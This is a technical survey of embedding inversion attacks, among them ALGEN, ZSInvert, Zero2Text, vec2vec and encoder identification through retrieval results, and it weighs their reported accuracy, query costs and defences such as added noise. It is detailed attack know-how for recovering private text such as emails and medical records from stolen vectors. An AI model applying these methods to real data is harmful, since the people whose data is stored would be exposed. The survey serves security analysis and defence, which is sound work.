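Random vectors scored 0.07, so ALGEN's scores reflect information from the stolen vectors. The generator reached only 0.54 on vectors from its own encoder, which need no conversion. Better conversion could therefore raise the scores only modestly, and the small generator is the main limit. Kim and colleagues later found that ALGEN generally improved with a larger generator.

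The choice of test texts probably helped the attack. The web collection contains many standard phrases, and some of the best reconstructions are of such phrases. From ada-002 vectors, ALGEN reproduced a notice about TripAdvisor reviews word for word. It also reproduced most of an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo in Mexico, but got the city wrong, replacing the detail that distinguished the advertisement from similar ones with Las Vegas. In both cases the generator could have learned the standard wording from similar texts in its training data.

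Scores were lower on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages that Microsoft built around real search queries. For ada-002, ROUGE-L was 0.24 when the generator had trained on passages from that collection and 0.19 when it had trained on the other web texts. Recovery of named entities was also weak. On the original web texts, the F1 score from OpenAI vectors was 0.22 overall, 0.34 for organisations, 0.16 for countries and cities, and 0.14 for dates.

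*ALGEN* reports a ROUGE-L of about 0.10 with a single leaked pair and calls this a partially successful attack. The mathematics suggests that very little comes from the stolen vector. If the one leaked text has the vector v from the target encoder and a from the attacker's, the smallest matrix that fits is vᵀa/‖v‖², which gives

eW = (e·v / ‖v‖²) a

The result is always a multiple of a, so every stolen vector ends up on the same line as the leaked text's vector. It keeps only one piece of information about the stolen text, its similarity to the leaked one. The generator will therefore write much the same thing for every row, and a score of 0.10 is not far above the 0.07 for random vectors. The score passed 0.20 with 30 pairs, rose steeply up to 1,000 pairs, and changed little between 2,000 and 8,000.

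### Sharing alignment across languages

ALGEN works less well when the generator produces text in a different language from the stolen text. On ada-002 vectors of French passages, a French generator reached a ROUGE-L of 0.23 and an English one reached 0.12. Translating the English output into French raised its score by only 0.01.

An attacker may also have very few leaked pairs in a given language. For this case, *LAGO*, by Yu and colleagues, learns the maps for several languages together, assuming that related languages need similar maps. It first builds a graph in which each language is a point, and links two languages if the distance between them is below a threshold. One version measures distance by vocabulary and the other by grammar. In the grammatical version, English is 0.46 from French and 0.51 from Italian, and French is 0.55 from Italian. A threshold of 0.47 therefore links only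 English and French, while 0.56 links all three.

For each language i, Yu and colleagues then look for a matrix Wᵢ that fits the pairs in that language, keeps its entries small, and stays close to the matrices of linked languages. They minimise

Σᵢ ½ (‖Aᵢ − VᵢWᵢ‖² + λ‖Wᵢ‖²)

while allowing no entry of Wᵢ to differ by more than ε from the matching entry of a linked language's matrix. A second version has no fixed limit and instead adds a penalty that grows with the differences. If ε is very large, or the penalty zero, each language stands alone. Without the λ term, the result is then ALGEN.

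The tests covered seven western European languages. The table shows the results for an English generator on French vectors, using the better of LAGO's two versions in each case.

| Leaked pairs per language | ROUGE-L, ALGEN | ROUGE-L, LAGO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| 300 | 0.102 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 10% to 20%, which is about right for 100 and 300 pairs. The absolute gain is never more than 0.021, and all the scores are so low that few readers could reconstruct a message from the output. LAGO also requires pairs in each of the linked languages. Yu and colleagues think the generator is one limit, since it scores only about 0.25 on English passages even with English pairs.

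The same experiments show that cosine similarity is a poor measure of alignment. With ten pairs, ALGEN's converted vectors had an average similarity of 0.87 to the attacker's own vectors for the same texts, but the recovered text had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.10. The attacker's encoder probably produces vectors that all point in similar directions, so a high similarity is easy to reach.

### How ZSInvert works

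ZSInvert, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, needs query access to the target encoder but no leaked pairs. Like vec2text, it searches for the text whose vector is closest to the stolen one. But it uses a general language model to propose the words, so the attacker does not have to train an inverter for that encoder.

The search builds a text one token at a time. The language model receives the prompt "tell me a story" and proposes 30 likely first tokens. At each later step, the model proposes 30 plausible next tokens for each of the 30 partial texts, which makes 900 longer texts. The attacker embeds all 900 and keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector, judged by cosine similarity alone.

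The best result gives a rough idea of the target text's subject. The attacker then repeats the search with the prompt "write a sentence similar to:" followed by that result. The model now proposes words that suit the subject, so the second search starts much closer to the target.

A text with a high similarity can still have the wrong wording, so the attack uses a separate correction model to try to reconstruct the original from the search results. To train it, Zhang and colleagues embedded 400 MS MARCO passages with the open encoder Contriever and produced five rough reconstructions of each. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, to write the original passage from these reconstructions. Training took ten minutes on one graphics card. The correction model takes only text as input, so the attacker can use it with any encoder. Its output becomes the starting point for another search,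 and its later inputs include the results of all previous rounds.

Zhang and colleagues tested four encoders on MS MARCO passages, each cut to 32 tokens. Nine rounds took about 90 seconds per passage on one graphics card.

| Encoder | Token F1, search only | Token F1, with correction | Cosine similarity, search only | Cosine similarity, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
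| GTR | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GTE | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The correction model was trained only on Contriever reconstructions, but it helped far more on the other three encoders than on Contriever. This supports the claim that one correction model can serve many encoders. However, the training and test passages both came from MS MARCO, so the model may also have learned what passages in that collection usually look like.

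Correction raised token F1 but lowered cosine similarity. An attacker cannot calculate token F1 without the original text, so they can check only cosine similarity, by which the corrected text appears worse.

A reconstruction with a token F1 of about 0.5 can still reveal nearly all the important information in a passage. For example, one passage gave the cost of removing a 45-foot tree as about $450. The reconstruction had both numbers and the right subject, but different wording.

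In a separate test on Contriever, token F1 stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, whereas vec2text lost much of its accuracy over that range. The comparison is less favourable than it looks because longer texts contain more common words, which are easy to match, and because the cosine similarity of the reconstructions fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, by a second team, reports much lower token F1 scores for ZSInvert, 0.15 on GTR and 0.12 on GTE, using vectors with a little added noise. The noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because Zhang and colleagues found that the same amount made hardly any difference. The second team's texts were a mixture of search passages and answers from an online forum, which the correction model may have suited less well. But their score on GTR is less than half of what Zhang and colleagues reached even before correction.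 Until someone explains the gap, a token F1 of 0.5 to 0.6 is better treated as what ZSInvert can achieve on one collection than as its normal performance.

### The Enron test

Zhang and colleagues also tested ZSInvert on emails from employees of the energy company Enron to see whether an imperfect reconstruction could reveal confidential information. They used the first 32 tokens of each email and ran three rounds without the correction model, which took about 30 seconds per email. They then showed GPT-4 the original and the reconstruction and asked it to judge whether any information had leaked.

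| Encoder | Token F1 | Emails judged to leak information |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.64 | 86% |
| GTE | 0.35 | 82% |
| GTR | 0.30 | 88% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 0.22 | 92% |

GPT-4 had to answer yes or no to the question "Does the reconstructed email leak any information about the original email?" This is a very lenient test. If the original were "Anna Berg was admitted on 3 May", a reconstruction that mentioned only a hospital would count as a leak, just like one that gave her name and the date. The test did not assess whether the leaked information was confidential, or whether an attacker could distinguish it from the errors around it.

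The encoder with the lowest token F1 had the highest leakage rate, which suggests that the two scores measure different things. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 answered yes for an unrelated email in business English. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 82% to 92% leakage rate comes from the stolen vectors.

In one example, the original email congratulated a colleague on a promotion to "MD", presumably managing director. The reconstruction was ungrammatical but included the congratulations, the promotion and the title. Another email concerned St. Lucie County and a picture that was making money, and its reconstruction mentioned St. Lucie, the picture and the money. Someone searching stolen vectors for news of promotions or deals could use output like this. However, the emails have been public for many years, so the language model may have seen some of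 them in training, which would make them easier to reconstruct than private ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing the embeddings of confidential documents is equivalent to sharing the documents. This is sensible advice for a company deciding whom to trust with its vectors, but it overstates their results, because the attack failed to recover about half the words of a typical passage.

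### How Zero2Text works

ZSInvert embeds every candidate with the target encoder. With 900 candidates per token, one 32-token search takes about 28,000 queries, and nine rounds take more than 250,000. That is practical with an open encoder on the attacker's own machine, but slow and easy to notice with a commercial service. Zero2Text needs fewer queries because it estimates most of the similarities.

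The attacker needs the stolen vector, query access to the target encoder, a small language model and a local encoder. Kim and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-0.6B and the open encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, and trained neither. The text grows by one token in each round, as follows:

1. The language model proposes next tokens, and the attacker selects up to 1,000 candidates that differ enough from one another.
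2. The local encoder embeds the candidates, and a matrix W converts their vectors to the target encoder's space.
3. The attacker sends the most promising candidates to the target encoder and receives their true vectors.
4. These new pairs go into an updated W, which gives better estimates for the candidates that the attacker did not send.
5. The attacker keeps the ten best partial texts and starts the next round.

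The matrix W runs in the opposite direction from ALGEN's, from the attacker's space to the target's. Let L hold the local vectors of all the texts sent so far, and T their vectors from the target encoder. Then

W = (LᵀL + λI)⁻¹LᵀT

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is 0.1. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in W. The penalty makes the formula work even when there are few pairs, as in the first round, which provides only 150 pairs for vectors of 768 numbers.

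To rank the candidates, Kim and colleagues add two scores:

S = Z(y) + c × Z(cos(ℓW, e))

The first is the language model's score y for the token, which favours natural English. The second is the estimated similarity between the candidate's local vector ℓ, after conversion, and the stolen vector e. Z puts both on the same scale. The weight c measures how well W predicted the vectors of the texts the attacker has just sent. As the map improves, the stolen vector has more influence and the language model has less.

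An ALGEN attacker computes one mapping matrix and uses it for every text, while Zero2Text computes a new one for each stolen vector, mostly from texts that resemble the target. A single matrix can only roughly describe how two encoders differ across all texts, but it may be accurate enough for texts that are similar to each other. On medical texts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text's converted vectors had an average similarity of 0.61 to the true ones, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's.

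The number of queries falls by a fifth with each new token. From about the nineteenth token, the schedule allows less than one query per partial text, so the end of a reconstruction depends heavily on the map and the language model. On average, Zero2Text made 2,180 queries per text. Most were short fragments, and they totalled about 14,000 tokens, compared with 83,000 for vec2text with a beam width of 8.

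### What Zero2Text recovered

Kim and colleagues tested 200 MS MARCO passages and 200 texts from PubMed, a database of medical research. ALGEN and vec2text each had 1,000 pairs from a general web collection, not from the test collections.

| ROUGE-L on MS MARCO | Zero2Text | ALGEN | vec2text with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, smallest model | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
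| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Zero2Text's scores on the medical texts were within 0.03 of these, so it worked well on specialised material, which is its main advantage over ALGEN. When Kim and colleagues overwhelmed the stolen medical vectors with random noise, Zero2Text still scored 0.10 and ALGEN 0.09, by matching only common words. After subtracting these baseline scores, Zero2Text recovered about three times as much as ALGEN from text-embedding-3-small vectors.

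The table shows only which attack works best for someone who cannot collect more data, not that Zero2Text is better than vec2text in general. Vec2text normally trains on millions of pairs. With 1,000, its corrector had learned almost nothing, and the extra queries it made during the attack brought no consistent improvement. ALGEN was also at a disadvantage, because its pairs came from a different kind of text. An insider with leaked pairs from the same database would probably do better.

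Zero2Text recovered less from GTR than from either OpenAI encoder. Elaasar and Lopes used a very different attack and also recovered less from GTR than from text-embedding-3-small. This agreement makes it slightly more likely that the difference comes from the encoders themselves, though it is based on only two attacks.

In one example, Zero2Text and ALGEN each reconstructed a passage from its Qwen3 Embedding vector. The passage described BACnet, a communication protocol used mainly in building automation and in heating and ventilation. Zero2Text recovered the name BACnet, the building automation and the communication between devices. It missed the heating and ventilation, and added a claim that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry. ALGEN's version described a storage unit from a different organisation.

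Better components improved the results without any training. A stronger local encoder raised ROUGE-L for text-embedding-3-small from 0.26 to 0.29, and a larger language model generally helped too. The attack should therefore improve as new open models appear. Kim and colleagues restricted the output to unaccented Latin letters and other basic characters, so this version cannot spell a name such as Núñez correctly or recover text in Arabic or Chinese script.

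### What the attacker gives up

Whether skipping training saves queries depends on how many texts the attacker wants to recover. The table shows estimated total queries to the target encoder. The vec2text figures assume five million training passages, plus one query for the first guess at each. The ZSInvert figures assume nine rounds of 32 tokens.

| Attack | One text | 1,000 texts | One million texts |
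|---|---|---|---|
| ALGEN | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Zero2Text | 2,180 | 2.2 million | 2.2 billion |
| ZSInvert | 250,000 | 250 million | 250 billion |
| vec2text, one guess at a time | 10 million | 10 million | 60 million |
| vec2text, beam width of 8 | 10 million | 13 million | 3.2 billion |

Zhang and colleagues state that ZSInvert needs many fewer queries than vec2text, which is true for a handful of texts. After about 40 texts, vec2text needs fewer in total, even with beam search. Zero2Text needs fewer queries than vec2text run with one guess at a time for up to about 4,700 texts. An attacker interested in a few executives' emails would therefore choose a different method from one who has stolen a whole customer database. If someone has already released an inverter for the encoder, the attacker doesn't need to make vec2text's ten million training queries and has little reason to use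 the other methods on short texts.

The larger drawback is lower accuracy. No exact-match rate is reported for any of the three methods, but their other scores limit how high it could be. With text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 0.17 on the version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences. An exact reconstruction scores 1, so if 0.17 is an average over the texts, at most 17% were reconstructed exactly, and the true share is probably far lower. Elaasar and Lopes used a fully trained inverter on the same encoder and reconstructed 47% of health-related requests exactly, though those texts were shorter and more formulaic.

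An attacker would have good reason to train an inverter for a database of contracts or prescriptions, where one wrong figure changes the meaning. In medical or legal enquiries, the subject itself may be the secret, and an attacker can often learn it without training a model.

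## Experiments without access to the encoder

Most inversion attacks query the target encoder, either to create training pairs or to check guesses. A database operator might therefore try to stop them by using a private encoder or concealing which encoder it uses. Researchers have tried to get around these defences by imitating the hidden encoder, translating its vectors into the space of a known one, or identifying it from search results.

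### Imitating the encoder from leaked pairs

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has 8,000 leaked texts with their vectors but does not know the encoder and cannot query it. These pairs are too few to train an inverter well, so the attacker builds a surrogate, an imitation of the target encoder, and uses it to embed as many extra training texts as they like.

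The surrogate is a ready-made encoder followed by an adapter, a small layer that converts its vectors to the target encoder's space. The attacker trains only the adapter. For a batch of N leaked texts, let P be the matrix of target vectors and S the matrix of surrogate vectors. Training lowers

MSE(P, S) + ‖Q_P − Q_S‖² / N²

The first term is the mean squared difference between matching entries of P and S. The matrices Q_P and Q_S hold the cosine similarities of every pair of texts in the batch, so the second term trains the surrogate to reproduce the target encoder's similarities between texts.

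The surrogate's vectors for new texts may still differ systematically from the target encoder's, and an inverter trained on the surrogate's vectors would then do badly on the stolen ones. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a discriminator network learns to tell surrogate vectors from target vectors, while the surrogate learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish from the target's. The inverter, a conversational version of GPT-2, trains on both the leaked pairs and the surrogate's pairs.

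The table shows the results for OpenAI's ada-002. Scores for the two open encoders were slightly lower.

| Texts | ROUGE-L, leaked pairs only | ROUGE-L, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Film reviews | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| News | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The surrogate helped, but the reconstructions were still poor. Adversarial training helped only when leaked pairs were scarce. In a test on one of the open encoders, it raised ROUGE-L from 0.13 to 0.14 with 500 pairs and made no useful difference with 8,000. The choice of ready-made encoder changed the results by less than two percentage points, so the attacker did not have to guess the target encoder.

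Results on medical notes look far more alarming. Using 4,000 leaked pairs, Huang and colleagues recovered 99% of ages, 79% of diseases and 65% of medical history details in the first sentence of each note. An inverter trained on the leaked pairs alone recovered 8%, 19% and 17%, respectively.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the low scores on other texts. In the published examples, the inverter kept rare details such as "45-50%" and "pcm/icd" but swapped common words for synonyms, so that "a history of cardiomyopathy" became "a past of cardiomyopathy". Vec2text made the opposite mistake on notes from the same hospital database, getting general words right and specialised terms wrong. Huang and colleagues had enlarged the leaked set by adding altered copies of existing texts, a technique called data augmentation. If the leaked set included some of the test notes, the inverter could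 have memorised altered copies of them. The examples do not prove this, but the medical results need an independent check.

Kim and colleagues later tested the attack with 1,000 pairs from a general web collection. Its ROUGE-L was only 0.05 to 0.07 on search passages and medical texts, lower than the 0.09 that ALGEN scored on vectors overwhelmed with noise. The surrogate had failed to imitate OpenAI's encoders, as its vectors had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.01 to the true ones. Given the vector of a passage about a building automation protocol, the inverter produced a sentence about a programme for high-school students.

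This test was harder than the original because it used an eighth as many pairs and a different kind of text. However, ALGEN reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the search passages with the same number of pairs from the same collection. An attacker with leaked pairs would now have little reason to choose the older attack over ALGEN's least-squares alignment.

### The shared-geometry conjecture

An attacker may have no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this case, vec2vec, which translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one without needing any text embedded by both.

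The method relies on a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text, converge on a common structure, and that another network can learn to translate between their vectors without knowing which ones correspond.

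Suppose, for example, that a stolen database contains three clusters of vectors and the attacker's collection of public texts also forms three clusters.

| Stolen clusters | Attacker's clusters | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Sport and finance | 0.7 |
| A and C | Sport and health | 0.4 |
| B and C | Finance and health | 0.1 |

In each space, only one cluster belongs to both the 0.7 pair and the 0.4 pair. Cluster A must therefore be sport, which makes B finance and C health. The attacker now knows the subject of every stolen cluster without having read any of the texts. This works only if the two encoders produce matching similarities and the two collections cover similar subjects.

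### How vec2vec works

The attacker needs a set of vectors from the unknown encoder and a set from an encoder they can query. The two sets come from different texts. Vec2vec uses five small networks, which it trains together. The input adapters A₁ and A₂ move vectors from the two encoders' spaces into a shared space, the network T processes them there, and the output adapters B₁ and B₂ move them back out. The translation of a stolen vector u is

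F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

The translation F₂ runs in the opposite direction. A vector can also return to its own space through R₁(u) = B₁(T(A₁(u))).

The attacker has no correct translations to learn from, so training combines four losses that do not need them:

- The adversarial loss uses discriminators that try to tell translated vectors from real ones. Others try to tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from. The translator learns to fool them all.
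- The reconstruction loss, ‖R₁(u) − u‖², penalises changes to a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own.
- The cycle loss, ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖², penalises changes to a vector after translation into the other encoder's space and back.
- The geometry loss penalises translations that alter the pattern of dot products between vectors.

The reconstruction and cycle losses have matching terms for vectors from the known encoder.

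With the adversarial loss alone, a translator could swap emails about sport with emails about finance without penalty, as long as the overall mix of vectors looked right. The cycle loss would not penalise the swap either, because translating back would reverse it. The geometry loss can penalise it if sport and finance have different similarities to other subjects. When Jha and colleagues removed the geometry loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space, the share of correct matches for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to 0%.

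### What vec2vec recovered

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of one million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Training usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest to each translation, among 8,192 true vectors in the other space, belonged to the same text. They repeated the test with 8,192 medical records and 800 tweets.

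| Encoders | Average cosine similarity | Correct match, Wikipedia | Correct match, tweets | Correct match, medical records | Correct match without translation, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| GTE to GTR | 0.75 | 91% | 95% | 12% | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 80% | 1% | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

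The similarities are for the Wikipedia passages. The highest average in the results is 0.92, although the paper's introduction mentions 0.96.

The last row is not evidence that vec2vec works, because Stella and GTE vectors already match without translation. Both encoders started from BERT, as did E5. The other rows are more convincing. GTR started from T5 and Granite from RoBERTa, and their untranslated vectors matched no better than chance.

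Performance on medical records was much worse. When translating from E5 to GTR, the correct record ranked about 1,030th on average, compared with the 4,096th place expected from guessing, so the translation kept some information but rarely enough to identify the record. Cosine similarity fell only from 0.74 to 0.66, so it barely reflected the worse performance.

The translators also worked less well with CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text. Matching accuracy was 72% from CLIP to Granite and 35% in the other direction, but no more than 1% between CLIP and either GTE or E5. Jha and colleagues had more success translating between GTE and a Qwen encoder with four billion parameters, reaching 88% to 92% accuracy. However, this test had only 1,024 candidates, and training took 20 days.

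To infer attributes, they embedded the names of possible topics or diseases with the known encoder and found the ones nearest to each translated vector. With 19 topics, the nearest topic was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. True vectors from a single encoder did no better, at 24% to 34%, so translation lost little of the information this simple method could recover.

For medical records, the test counted a success if any of the ten nearest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, was correct. Between encoders with different starting models, the success rate was 9% to 36% with vec2vec translation, 3% to 20% without translation, and 76% to 100% with true vectors. In all six tests between encoders that started from BERT, the untranslated vectors revealed more diseases than the translated ones.

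Jha and colleagues also ran ZSInvert, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. ZSInvert queried only the known encoder. GPT-4o was asked the same lenient question as in the original ZSInvert test, and for the best pair of encoders it judged that 80% of the reconstructions leaked some information. For example, an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a garbled sentence about an employee complaint to the public.

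Errors in translation make the wording much harder to recover. When a translated vector has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the correct one, even the true text scores only 0.80 when the attacker embeds it as a guess, and a wrong text can score higher. The attacker therefore loses the near-perfect match that confirms a guess in an ordinary vec2text attack.

### How much data vec2vec needs

Jha and colleagues reduced the number of GTE vectors while keeping one million GTR vectors. A stolen database would be enough for training only if it were large.

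| GTE vectors | Correct match, GTE to GTR |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between encoders with different starting models reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data, compared with 14 of 15 between related encoders. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A real attacker has no correct matches to test against, so they would have to judge each run by its losses or by whether the recovered text made sense.

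The tests on tweets, emails and medical records also gave the attacker an advantage, because Jha and colleagues had trained the translators on Wikipedia vectors from the supposedly unknown encoder. Someone who had stolen only a hospital's database would have no such vectors and would have to train on the hospital's vectors and on public texts, which might cover different subjects. The tests show that a trained translator can work on unfamiliar text, but not that an attacker could train one with only the hospital's vectors from that encoder.

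### Faster methods

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial training with a simpler procedure. It centres each set of vectors on its average and sorts each set into 20 clusters. It then pairs clusters across the two sets by comparing how similar the clusters within each set are to one another. Because clustering can go wrong, the procedure repeats the clustering and pairing 30 times and combines the results.

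The paired clusters serve as landmarks. The procedure lists each vector's similarities to them, then matches the vector with the average of the 50 vectors in the other space that have the most similar lists. From these rough pairs it calculates an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the vectors and may also reflect them. It applies the matrix, finds better matches and calculates a new matrix, repeating this 50 to 100 times.

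The procedure used only about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and took less than ten minutes without a graphics processor. It correctly matched 96% to 100% of texts in all 20 tests between the five text encoders. From E5 to GTR, it matched 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. Only the GTE and GTR pair was difficult. Dar had to use 30 clusters for it, and some runs still matched only about 90%.

In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) compared vec2vec and mini-vec2vec with their own related method, GeoWarP, on a harder task, aligning image encoders with language models. They used 21 pairs of models and a collection of captioned photographs. On a scale from 0 for perfect matching to 0.5 for chance, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. Jha and colleagues designed vec2vec for text, so this result does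 not show that it fails between text encoders.

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matching image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006 on the same scale. GeoWarP therefore found the general subject but not the exact match. It also worked to some extent when the images and captions came from different datasets, which suggests that an attack may still work when the attacker's public texts differ from the stolen ones. A few known pairs improved the results considerably.

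Neither Dar's experiments nor the tests of GeoWarP tested whether text could be recovered from translated vectors. A correct match shows that a translated vector is closer to its target than to other vectors in the test, but the two may still be too far apart for an attacker to recover names or dates. The faster methods have eliminated most of the computing time needed for translation, but no experiment has yet shown how much more text an attacker could recover with them.

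### Criticism of the conjecture

Critics question whether networks converge as they grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can get higher similarity scores simply because of how the scores are calculated. They corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for randomly shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for scores that compare whole spaces, but remained for scores that compare each item's nearest neighbours. Larger models agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

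*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes some of the similarity between language models to their shared transformer architecture. It compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made the models less alike.

These findings weaken the idea that all capable models are converging on a single representation of reality, but an attacker needs only two encoders that are similar enough to translate between. The five text encoders in the translation experiments were similar enough, whatever the reason. All five are transformers with fewer than 300 million parameters, trained to place related texts close together. Given these findings, translation may work less well with a very different encoder.

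Schnaus and colleagues found that centered kernel alignment (CKA) predicts how well vectors from two models can be aligned without paired examples. Its standard form requires vectors for the same items from both models, so an attacker cannot calculate it for an encoder they cannot query. A database operator could use it to check how closely a private encoder resembles public ones.

### Identifying the encoder from search results

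Translation is unnecessary if the attacker can find out which encoder the database uses and query it. The embedding inference attack by Raelijohn and colleagues identifies the encoder by comparing search results. Let Sᵥ be the set of documents that the target returns for a query, and S_c the set that a candidate encoder retrieves. The Jaccard index is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either:

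J = |Sᵥ ∩ S_c| / |Sᵥ ∪ S_c|

If the target returns documents 4, 9 and 17 and the candidate returns 4, 9 and 23, the Jaccard similarity J is 2/4, or 0.5, regardless of the order of the documents. Any value below 1 rules out the candidate. The attacker continues until one candidate is left, which usually takes only a few ordinary questions.

A single query can rule out every wrong encoder. Of the machine-written questions, 17% did this when the system returned three documents and 61% did when it returned five. All 11 instructions, such as "Short answer only", and all 11 questions about the system itself separated the 13 encoders. These instructions and questions have little to do with the documents, so different encoders tend to return different documents for them.

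The attacker needs the target's documents and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one. The method therefore suits an attack on a search tool for public documents, where the users' questions are secret, but not an attack on a private company archive. Even after identifying the search tool's encoder, the attacker would still need to obtain the vectors of users' questions before inverting them.

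Raelijohn and colleagues also tried the attack on AnythingLLM, an open-source program for building chatbots that answer from documents. They used three encoders, and every hand-written query distinguished them. The chatbot often refused to answer strings of random letters, but the program still showed the documents it had retrieved.

A reranker did not seem to help the defender. With one in place, 1,860 questions ruled out all the wrong encoders, up from 1,249. However, the attacker's copies had no reranker, so the right encoder might also have returned different documents and been ruled out, an error the count does not include. Differences in how the target and the attacker split documents into chunks could cause the same problem. Raelijohn and colleagues tested neither these differences nor commercial encoders.

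They then tried a minimum similarity, below which the system returns no document. The table shows the effect on the attack with three documents per query and on search with three of the encoders.

| Minimum similarity | Questions that separate all encoders | Recall@1000, e5-large-v2 | Recall@1000, GTR | Recall@1000, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
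| 0.60 | 194 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

With thresholds of 0.50 and above, none of the random strings, instructions or questions about the system could separate all the encoders. But an attacker needs only one question that does, and if they know the threshold, they can look for one on their own machine before sending anything to the target. The strictest threshold left few such questions, but it made search much worse with two of the encoders. e5-large-v2 gives even unrelated texts high similarities, so the threshold removed almost nothing and search with that encoder was unaffected.

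The system could also hide the retrieved documents, which would stop this version of the attack but prevent users from checking an answer's sources. Raelijohn and colleagues suggest adding random documents to the results, but warn that this could make a chatbot's answers worse.

### How far secrecy protects a database

Hiding the name of a public encoder gives little protection. An attacker with stolen vectors can identify the encoder by comparing them with vectors from public encoders, which worked in every trial that Liu and colleagues ran on page images. The attacker can then use vec2text or any other attack that relies on querying the encoder.

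A private encoder is a more serious obstacle, as long as outsiders cannot query it. Without queries or leaked pairs of text and vectors, the best published attack recovers subjects and occasional names, and it has worked only on public encoders. No study here tested a company's own encoder using only vectors stolen from that company.

Fine-tuning a public model does not necessarily produce a private vector space. Separate teams trained E5, GTE and Stella from BERT, yet 99% to 100% of their vectors for Wikipedia passages matched without translation. A company that fine-tunes BERT on its own documents may produce vectors that an attacker can compare directly with a public encoder's. The company can test this by embedding a few thousand texts with both encoders.

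A private encoder is also hard to keep secret. Every employee or customer who can submit text and see the resulting vector has query access, and a copy of the weights gives an outsider the same access. If the encoder leaks, the company can re-embed its documents with a new one, but this does not protect vectors that someone has already copied.

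## Tests of added noise and differential privacy

A database owner can alter the vectors instead of trying to keep the encoder secret. The simplest way is to add a small random number to every entry before storing the vector. For a text x with the vector φ(x), the owner stores

φ(x) + λz

Each entry of z is a separate draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number λ, which some papers call σ, sets the amount of noise. In the first tests, a small amount of noise stopped most inversion and barely affected search. Attackers who adapt to the noise have since recovered much more text.

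### Why noise can hurt inversion before search

In a vector with 768 entries and length 1, a typical entry is about 0.036 in size, so noise with λ = 0.01 changes it by more than a quarter. The squares of 768 standard normal numbers sum to about 768, so the noise has a length of about λ√768, or 0.28.

Search is affected much less. For a query vector q of length 1 and a stored vector e, the similarity score becomes

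q·(e + λz) = q·e + λ(q·z)

The term q·z is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, and its standard deviation equals the length of q, which is 1. The typical error in the score is therefore λ, regardless of how many entries the vector has, because only the noise along the query's direction, one of 768, affects the score. If the owner also adds noise to queries, the standard deviation of the error rises to √(2λ² + 768λ⁴).

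| λ | Length of the noise | Error in the score, clean query | Error in the score, noisy query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

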